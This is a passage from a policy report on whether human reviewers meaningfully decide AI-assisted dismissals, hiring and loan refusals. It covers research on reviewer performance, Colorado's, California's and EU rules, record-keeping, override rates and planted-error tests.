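
It therefore matters whether people or the AI perform better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. This is consistent with the argument that reviewers can make fewer useful overrides when a model is more accurate.

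The results vary too much between experiments for the averages to predict how a particular employer's managers will perform. The tasks also include creative work, where success means something different from a correct refusal. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

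Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a lender might do better if the model estimated the risk of default and the loan officer checked whether the documents were complete and current. If both estimate the risk, the officer has many chances to overturn a good estimate.

### Conditions for useful review

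#### Workload

Reviewers may miss errors when they are hurried. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

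In a sample of 92 requests, the court refused none on any of the grounds the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to justify refusal. The students who worked without AI rejected 73% of the seriously defective cases they reviewed. They had ten minutes per case and a checklist, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. Still, an employer that gives managers four minutes to review a dismissal has little reason to expect them to do better than the court.

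#### Seeing the AI output first

An AI score may *anchor* a reviewer, keeping their judgement too close to it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that reviewers may then look for evidence to confirm the score, and recommends randomised tests that include reviewers who haven't seen it. None of the experiments described here varied whether people saw the AI output before or after forming their own view.

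In the Danish study, the fairest selections came from searches that recruiters made after seeing the AI's list, which complicates the usual advice to hide the output at first. A list of candidates may give a recruiter ideas, whereas a recommendation to dismiss someone mainly suggests an answer. For dismissals, an employer could have managers read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This would take longer, and the employer should test whether it improves decisions before requiring it everywhere.

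#### Independent information

A reviewer who has only the information the model used will struggle to improve on an accurate model. Khoei's loan underwriters did better than automated systems during the pandemic because they could allow for changes missing from the models' training data. The warehouse manager could gain a similar advantage by asking the worker why output fell.

But extra information doesn't always help. An interviewer may learn that an applicant supports the same football team and mistake warmth for evidence of ability. Before letting managers override a score, an employer should therefore decide what kinds of new information would justify it. These would clearly include medical leave that the summary omitted, but not a general feeling about the worker.

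#### Feedback

People can't learn when to trust an AI system if nobody tells them which of their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. Only 10 included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment was a single session without practice.

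When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did an estimated 0.30 standard deviations better, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit. None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Still, it is plausible that fluent explanations make people trust an output too much until they have seen such explanations turn out to be wrong.

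Employment and lending rarely provide such feedback, especially about refusals. Employers could partly make up for this by training managers on closed cases whose complete files establish the right answer. They could also slip a few such cases into the ordinary workload to see whether managers still catch errors.

Such checks become more important as the AI improves, because a manager who has seen 200 accurate summaries may stop opening the underlying files. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 dissertation by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found signs that recruiters with high-quality AI were "falling asleep at the wheel". More experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

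#### Visible errors

Reviewers can catch an error only if something they see reveals it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' own experiment had little chance of noticing bias, because a recommendation of two well-qualified candidates looks reasonable whatever their race.

An employer that relies on managers to find such biases case by case, without a statistical audit, will probably miss most of them.

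### Directing review to suspect cases

An employer with limited time could have people review only the decisions most likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to find them. The method scores each person twice, once as they are and once with characteristics such as sex, race and age group changed to those of the favoured group. If someone fails the first time but passes the second, Barach counts the original decision as harmful. People then review the decisions in order of how much the score changed.

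In a test on 14,653 records, reviewing the top 5% uncovered 55% of the harmful decisions, compared with 6% for a random selection. Further review soon brought diminishing returns, and finding 80% of the harmful decisions required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

Barach simulated hiring decisions with real records from a US census dataset, training a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and treating a high predicted income as success in a job application. No employer's system or human reviewer took part. About 0.9% of the decisions, or roughly 130, were harmful, so the top 5% would contain about 73 of them. If reviewers corrected 40% of those, they would help 29 people, or 22% of everyone harmed.

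The method also uses the same calculation to define harmful decisions and to find them, so the test doesn't show that it would find decisions an independent expert considers unfair. The calculation already identifies every rejection that would have become a pass, and an employer could review those 130 cases. That would help against the biases it tests for, but it wouldn't reveal that a summary had omitted someone's medical leave. To catch such omissions, the employer could have a second model read the full file and send the case to a manager whenever its recommendation differed from the summary's.

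Lenders can instead use the model's uncertainty to decide which cases people review. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers how review might go wrong when a yellow flag marks uncertain predictions. The loan officer may ignore the flag and accept a mistaken refusal, or may turn an uncertain approval into a refusal. The officer might change an approval because of information the model lacked, but might also do so out of prejudice or because the flag looked like a warning.

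A lender could reduce the risk of new wrongful refusals by requiring officers to cite specific evidence, such as an undisclosed debt, before they reverse an approval. It should also have them review a small random sample of the unflagged cases, because a model can give a wrong output with high confidence, and the lender would otherwise have no way to find out how many mistakes went unflagged.

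## What shows that a person made the decision

An employer can test its managers on closed cases, but a rejected applicant, a regulator or a court usually starts with a single decision and the name of whoever signed it. These outsiders can only check whether the signer was in a position to decide and whether the records suggest that the signer did so, because they cannot see whether the signer thought about the case.

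### Six tests

Laws and guidance on human review repeatedly use the same six tests, though few include all six. A nominal sign-off can pass any one of these tests.

| Test | What would count | How a nominal sign-off could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | The manager can stop the action without permission or penalty | The manager has the power and never uses it |
| Competence | The manager knows the job or the loan, and what the system can't measure | A well-trained manager doesn't look |
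| Enough time | The schedule leaves room to read the source record | The file stays open on the screen during lunch |
| Other information | The manager read the file or spoke to the person | The manager skims the file for support for the score |
| Reasons tied to the source record | The reasons cite facts in the file and deal with those that point the other way | The manager copies the citations from the AI output |
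| Departures from the AI | Managers sometimes reach a different result | Managers overturn a few outputs at random |

A manager who lacked the authority, competence or time to decide almost certainly didn't make the decision. But the warehouse manager could have all three and still approve the dismissal after reading six lines. It is better evidence if the manager consulted other information and wrote down reasons, because these are things the manager actually did.

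The most convincing sign is a relevant fact in the written reasons that isn't in the AI output. If the warehouse manager writes that the worker's productivity fell only after a period of medical leave, the manager must have learned that from the file, the worker or a colleague. Reasons that contain nothing beyond the AI summary don't show that the manager read the file, though the manager may have read it and found that the summary covered everything important.

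### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has put most of these tests into a single set of rules under *Senate Bill 26-189*. The bill became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers employment, lending, housing, insurance and several other areas.

The act doesn't require a person to make or approve any decision. It imposes duties on an employer or lender when an AI output "materially influences" a decision, which means the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The employer or lender must tell people in advance that it uses the system. If the decision is unfavourable, the employer or lender has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

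Evidence that a person really made the decision can therefore free the employer from these duties. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act does not automatically exempt decisions that a person reviews. An employer might still be able to argue that the system had no material influence if its staff examine every output alongside the underlying information and apply their own judgement.

The main dispute over the rules was how much influence counts as "material". Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, describes the two alternative standards in the attorney general's August draft. Under the stricter one, an output would be exempt only if its effect was trifling. Under the other, it could count as minor if independent information played a significantly larger role. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, objected that the stricter standard would cover nearly every model output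 in a credit decision, even where other factors drove the result. The state chose the more lenient standard.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The state presumes that an output influenced the decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about the person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided

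- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority and the subject-matter expertise to conduct that review, or
- reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer would have no evidence to rebut it with.

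This rightly puts the burden of proof on the employer, which knows what its manager read and can keep a record of it, whereas the applicant knows only the result.

The presumption was narrower in earlier drafts. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, the August version applied only when the output was consistent with the final outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this version confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy", because a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption. In the adopted text, as quoted by Staney, the presumption depends on whether the employer saw the output, and disagreement with the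 output is one way to rebut it. This treats accurate and inaccurate tools alike at the outset, but it also applies the presumption to more decisions, when the Chamber had wanted it to apply to fewer.

#### Applicants below the line

A rule that covers only outputs someone reviewed could miss the 950 applicants whose scores nobody opened. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* avoided this by also covering outputs that an employer uses to screen what the decision-maker sees. In one example from the draft, an employer uses a system to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the other 77 all receive notices. The act also treats leaving someone unselected as something the employer did to them, since its definition of an adverse outcome includes denying someone selection for an opportunity.

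#### Status and enforcement

Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. The act takes effect on 1 January whether or not they are. But only the attorney general can enforce it, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a case brought by Elon Musk's xAI. Mills (2026) explains in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI sued in April over the 2024 law that the act replaced. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the attorney general agreed to a stay on 27 April, before the act became law.

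Enforcement will probably be light even after the stay ends, so an employer's description of its own review will often go unchecked. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation when a fix is possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The act gives individuals no new right to sue. For its first year, the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

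### The exclusion for summaries

Colorado's act might not cover the warehouse summary. The act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A separate provision excludes using a system to summarise information for a reviewer if the system doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

The six lines about the worker contain no score or recommendation. If the tool added a seventh line, "recommend dismissal", the employer would probably have to explain the system's role and offer a review. Without that line, the employer could argue that it doesn't owe the worker an explanation or a review, even if the manager read nothing else.

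Lee and colleagues' experiments with financial documents suggest that this is the wrong place to draw the line, because summaries without any recommendation often changed the decisions that models made from them. The exclusion would mean very little if every choice of facts counted as an inference about what matters, though one could argue that choosing six facts out of 40 pages is such an inference. A better exclusion would apply only when the reviewer also reads the source record. The employer would then have to show that the summary helped the manager read the file and didn't replace it.

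### Review after the decision

If the act applies and the outcome is unfavourable, the person can ask for "meaningful human review". The act requires a reviewer who

- has authority to approve, change or override the decision,
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- has training in how to conduct the review,
- doesn't default to the system's output, and
- knows enough about the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors to understand it.

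According to Staney, the adopted rules require the employer to confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". According to Byte Back, the August draft also called for a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker where feasible and protected from managerial pressure.

The ban on AI assistance prevents the employer from having a second model approve the first one's work. But it also deprives reviewers of useful help, since the assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested made reviewers somewhat more accurate and faster. A reviewer of the warehouse dismissal may have to find the medical leave in 40 pages without such help. The ban seems reasonable for a file of that length, which a person can read in an hour or two, but less so for several years of a borrower's bank statements. A rule that allowed search and highlighting but banned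 scores and recommendations would keep most of the protection.

Review is available only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law firm Ogletree Deakins asks whether this requires reconsidering all of hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants, and whether the answer would differ if a résumé-sorting tool had screened out only 15. Under the August draft, what is reasonable would have depended on the size and reversibility of the harm, the deployer's size and capacity, and the supply of qualified reviewers. Review would have been presumed reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. By those factors, a dismissed worker has a strong claim to review, stronger than that of an applicant who lost one of many possible interviews.

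If the employer took the full 45 days, the warehouse worker would go more than six weeks without pay before learning the result.

### California's two sets of rules

California regulates dismissals more directly. Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. It bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person review the output and corroborate it with other information.

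Requiring corroboration is better than requiring a signature, because the manager has to open something besides the AI output. Checking the production records, for example, would expose a false claim that the worker had missed a target. But corroboration wouldn't expose the omission in the warehouse case, because the personnel file supports all six lines. The manager also has to look for information that would weaken the case for dismissal.

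An employer can try to avoid the duty by calling the AI output merely one factor, as banks can after SCHUFA. Colorado's presumption is a useful complement because it makes the employer's description insufficient without evidence.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start to apply on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

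| Test | Colorado: rebutting the presumption | Colorado: later review | California: privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To conduct an independent review | To approve, change or override | To make or change the decision |
| Competence | Subject-matter expertise | Training, and an understanding of the output | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Time | The time reasonably necessary | Up to 45 days to complete the review | No separate test |
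| Other information | Substantial information besides the output | Relevant primary evidence | Any other relevant information |
| Departures | A decision inconsistent with the output | Must not default to the output | No separate test |

A manager who reads only the six-line summary fails California's privacy test, because the personnel file is plainly relevant. But the rules on automated decisions don't apply to a business that passes the test, so it has a strong reason to conclude that it passes. The rules also exempt many small firms. Businesses they cover must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, hiring systems are exempt from that requirement if they assess only the ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. That exemption could cover a large share of the screening tools that reject applicants.

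### European rules and AI companies' terms

The EU's Platform Work Directive allows only people to decide to terminate accounts and contracts. It also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the competence, training and authority to override those systems, and to protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This addresses the case of a manager who has the formal power to refuse but is afraid to use it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, so what a courier can rely on depends on the country. Ordinary warehouse employees aren't platform workers, so the directive doesn't cover them, though a national law may go further.

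Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has given loan applicants a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this one doesn't depend on whether the decision was "solely" automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. But the review comes afterwards, so the lender can refuse the loan before anyone has looked at the application.

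Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. A person needs these abilities to make a real decision, but having them doesn't show that the person made one. The requirements won't apply to hiring and credit systems until December 2027.

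Some AI companies require human review in their terms of use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas including employment and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, treats decisions about employment and creditworthiness as high-risk and requires a qualified professional to review the output before it becomes final, but only for consumer-facing uses. These terms can apply to an employer in a country with no relevant law. But they don't specify how long a review should take or what the reviewer must read, and a rejected applicant has no contract with the AI company to enforce.

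### Rejecting 950 applicants

Time is the easiest of the six tests to check, because arithmetic can rule out some claims. For example, an employer that will interview 50 of 1,000 applicants might say that a recruiter decided on each of the 950 rejections.

| Time per application | Total for 950 | What a recruiter could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.6 hours | Read the score and a job title, then click |
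| 1 minute | 15.8 hours | Skim the latest job and check one requirement |
| 3 minutes | 47.5 hours | Read a short CV and compare it with the main requirements |
| 10 minutes | 158.3 hours | Read the full application and write brief reasons |

If the recruiter opened the ranking at 2 p.m. and sent all 950 rejections before 5 p.m., nobody could have read the applications. The employer can establish this from the timestamps alone.

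An average review time can hide how little time some applicants received. A recruiter might spend 20 minutes on each of 120 applicants near the cut-off and ten seconds on each of the other 830. That comes to about 42 hours, or an average of 2.7 minutes per applicant, which sounds like a real review of everyone. The employer should report how the recruiter divided the time, especially among the lowest-ranked applicants.

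Ten seconds can be enough for some decisions. If a job requires a nursing licence and the application shows that the person doesn't have one, a recruiter can confirm that almost at once. But ten seconds isn't enough to judge whether experience in a care home makes up for less time in a hospital. The minimum time should therefore depend on the question the recruiter has to answer.

A long review time is weaker evidence that a person made the decision than a short one is that they didn't. A recruiter can leave each CV open for three minutes while answering emails, and has a reason to do so if the employer sets a three-minute minimum. Reviews also tend to get shorter as the afternoon goes on, falling from three minutes to 30 seconds, and a monthly average won't show this.

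Instead of spending 47.5 hours reviewing all 950 rejected applicants, the employer could have recruiters spend three minutes on each of the 100 just below the cut-off and on each of a random 50 from the other 850, which would take 7.5 hours. The random 50 would give some indication of how many good candidates are ranked too low, although a sample that small would reveal only a frequent problem. The remaining 800 rejections would still be automated decisions, and the employer should tell those applicants so and give them a way to ask for a review.

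### A sign-off record for the warehouse case

A dismissal leaves room for a fuller record. Here are two that the warehouse manager might write after receiving the six-line summary.

| Entry | Inadequate record | Adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | "Approved by shift manager" | The manager's name, with a note that the manager may refuse without further permission |
| What they read | "AI summary reviewed" | The full 40-page file on Tuesday, from 10.05 to 11.20, then the summary |
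| The worker's account | None | Met the worker on Wednesday, who linked the fall in output to an illness |
| What the summary left out | None | A period of medical leave (pages 22–24) |
| Reasons | "Output below target despite warnings" | "Output met the target before the leave (pages 9–14) and fell after it. Neither warning mentions the leave (pages 31 and 34)." |
| Alternatives | None | Lighter duties, or a lower target for eight weeks |
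| Decision | Dismiss | Refuse the dismissal, lower the target and reassess in eight weeks |
| Follow-up | None | Told the team that runs the tool about the omission |

The inadequate record contains no false statements and names a person with authority, but the manager could have written all of it from the summary. It also gives the worker nothing specific to dispute, because the worker agrees that output was below target.

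A record that ended in dismissal would be just as good as the adequate record, in which the worker is spared, if it set out what the manager had learned and cited the pages. The manager might have learned, for example, that output stayed low through two months of lighter duties and that the worker's doctor saw no connection with the illness. The record should refer to the pages on medical leave without copying health details that others in the company don't need to see.

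A language model could write the adequate record in seconds if someone gave it the file. It could even invent a plausible doubt and resolve it. The written reasons therefore need support from evidence that the manager didn't compose, such as the log of when the manager opened the file, the calendar entry for the meeting and the worker's own account of what was discussed. If the log shows that the manager had the file open for 40 seconds, well-written reasons don't show that the manager made the decision.

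Recording the manager's provisional view before revealing an AI recommendation gives even stronger evidence, because the manager can't copy a recommendation they haven't seen. If the manager later changes that view, the record should include the reason. The change may be proper, for example if the system flagged a third warning that the manager had overlooked.

Few laws require records of this kind. Colorado makes deployers keep the records they reasonably need to demonstrate compliance for three years, but the act's examples are software version numbers, change logs and documents about fixes, which describe the system, not the reviewer. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with the state in October, proposed records of what human reviewers considered. Employers that expect to rebut Colorado's presumption will need similar records anyway.

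The notice a worker receives can contain much less detail than the internal record. The August draft's example notice for a refused promotion states that two people reviewed the decision and gives performance scores and a technical assessment as the reasons. A reader can't tell whether the reviewers looked at the employee's work or only confirmed the scores. The notice would be more useful if it also listed what the reviewers had read.

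### Override rates and planted errors

An employer can track the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that its reviewers change, over many decisions. A reviewer approving 3,000 recommendations in a row is reason for suspicion, but the override rate alone isn't enough to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

In the earlier notation, where $p$ is the model's error rate and $c$ and $f$ are the shares of wrong and correct outputs that the reviewer overturns,

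$$\text{Override rate} = pc + (1-p)f$$

An employer that knows only the total can't work out the three quantities behind it. The following examples are invented.

| Situation | $p$ | $c$ | $f$ | Override rate | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive reviewer | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 2 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewer | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 90 |
| Good model, arbitrary reviewer | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 108 |

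The attentive and inattentive reviewers both override 1% of outputs, but the attentive reviewer leaves 2 errors and the inattentive reviewer leaves 90. The arbitrary reviewer overrides 10% and has the worst results. An employer that set a target of 5% overrides, for example, would push its attentive reviewers towards overturning correct outputs.

Colorado's rules give employers a mild incentive to depart from AI outputs, because they list a departure as evidence of independence. In a single case the inference is sound. If the score was high and the manager still rejected the applicant, the score probably didn't cause the rejection. A history of departures is weaker evidence, because an employer could produce one by departing from the AI output in a few unimportant cases.

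An employer can use *planted errors* to distinguish between the reviewers in the table. It takes closed cases in which it has established the right answer, attaches a wrong AI output to each, and mixes them into the ordinary workload. With 40 such cases, the attentive reviewer would catch about 36 and the inattentive one about 4. The employer should also plant cases with correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

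Several details determine whether the results mean anything:

- The errors must resemble real ones. For summaries, that means leaving out an important fact, not inserting an absurd one.
- Reviewers may know that planted cases exist but shouldn't be able to recognise them.
- Someone must remove each planted case before the final action, so that no real person receives a rejection or dismissal because of a test.
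- There must be enough cases. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

Planted errors are hard to use for dismissals because there are too few cases. A warehouse manager may handle two a year, so a planted case would stand out and a useful sample would take decades to collect. An employer can instead pool results from many managers or run the test openly as a training exercise, though people will be more careful when they know they are being tested. Evidence about dismissals therefore has to come more from the record of each decision. For loans and hiring, where one person may review thousands of outputs, planted errors are more informative than any form the reviewer fills in.

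A bad result isn't necessarily the reviewer's fault. If most managers miss the same planted omission, the employer should first ask whether they had time to open the file and whether it was easy to find on the screen.

### Objections on cost and delay

Business groups have fought Colorado's rules mainly on practical grounds. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology companies, banks and others pressed the attorney general in October over the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. AFSA argued that lenders would need time to set up a team of trained reviewers who can consult the primary evidence. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asked for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules.

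The complaint about timing is a good one. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, six weeks before the act takes effect. Training reviewers and changing software to keep better records takes longer than that, although the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page had shown draft rules since August. As Crenshaw points out, the state's assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind it. The suspension of enforcement gives employers some relief, but they can't know how long the suspension will last.

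The missing cost estimate is also a fair criticism, and the example of the 950 applicants allows a rough one. If a recruiter's time costs $40 an hour, spending three minutes on every rejection would cost $1,900, or $2 per applicant. Five recruiters sharing the work would each spend about nine and a half hours on it, so the delay would be little more than a day. Later review takes less time if few people ask for it. If 5% of the 950 requested one and each review took half an hour, the total would be about 24 hours. These figures leave out training, software and legal advice, which would be a greater burden for a small firm.

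Reading everything takes many more hours at ten times the volume, but neither Colorado's act nor California's privacy rules requires an employer to do it. An employer that can't spare the time for a real review can say openly that a system made the decision, and accept the duties to notify people and, where it is reasonable, to reconsider. It can't fairly skip the 47.5 hours of review and still claim the legal benefit of having done it.

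Crenshaw also argues that the presumption discourages human review because it covers decisions that a trained person reached independently. An employer might indeed see no reason to have a person decide if the duties apply either way. But in the hiring example, the manager who interviewed every candidate can probably rebut the presumption with records that most interviewers already keep. Managers who review carefully but write nothing down are at greater risk of failing to rebut it, and they will have to start keeping records.

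The Chamber also asks for an exclusion for tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as a cut-off. This is sensible when the cut-off applies to a plain fact, such as whether the applicant holds a licence. Excluding tools that apply any threshold would create a serious loophole, because "reject everyone who scores below 60" is also a fixed rule, even though the AI system produces the score.

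Delay can also harm the person the decision is about. A borrower who needs a car for a new job may prefer an imperfect answer today to a careful one next week. In a dismissal, delay usually favours the worker, who is still paid while the manager reads the file. The employer pays an extra day's wages, but that is small compared with what the worker could lose if nobody notices the medical leave.
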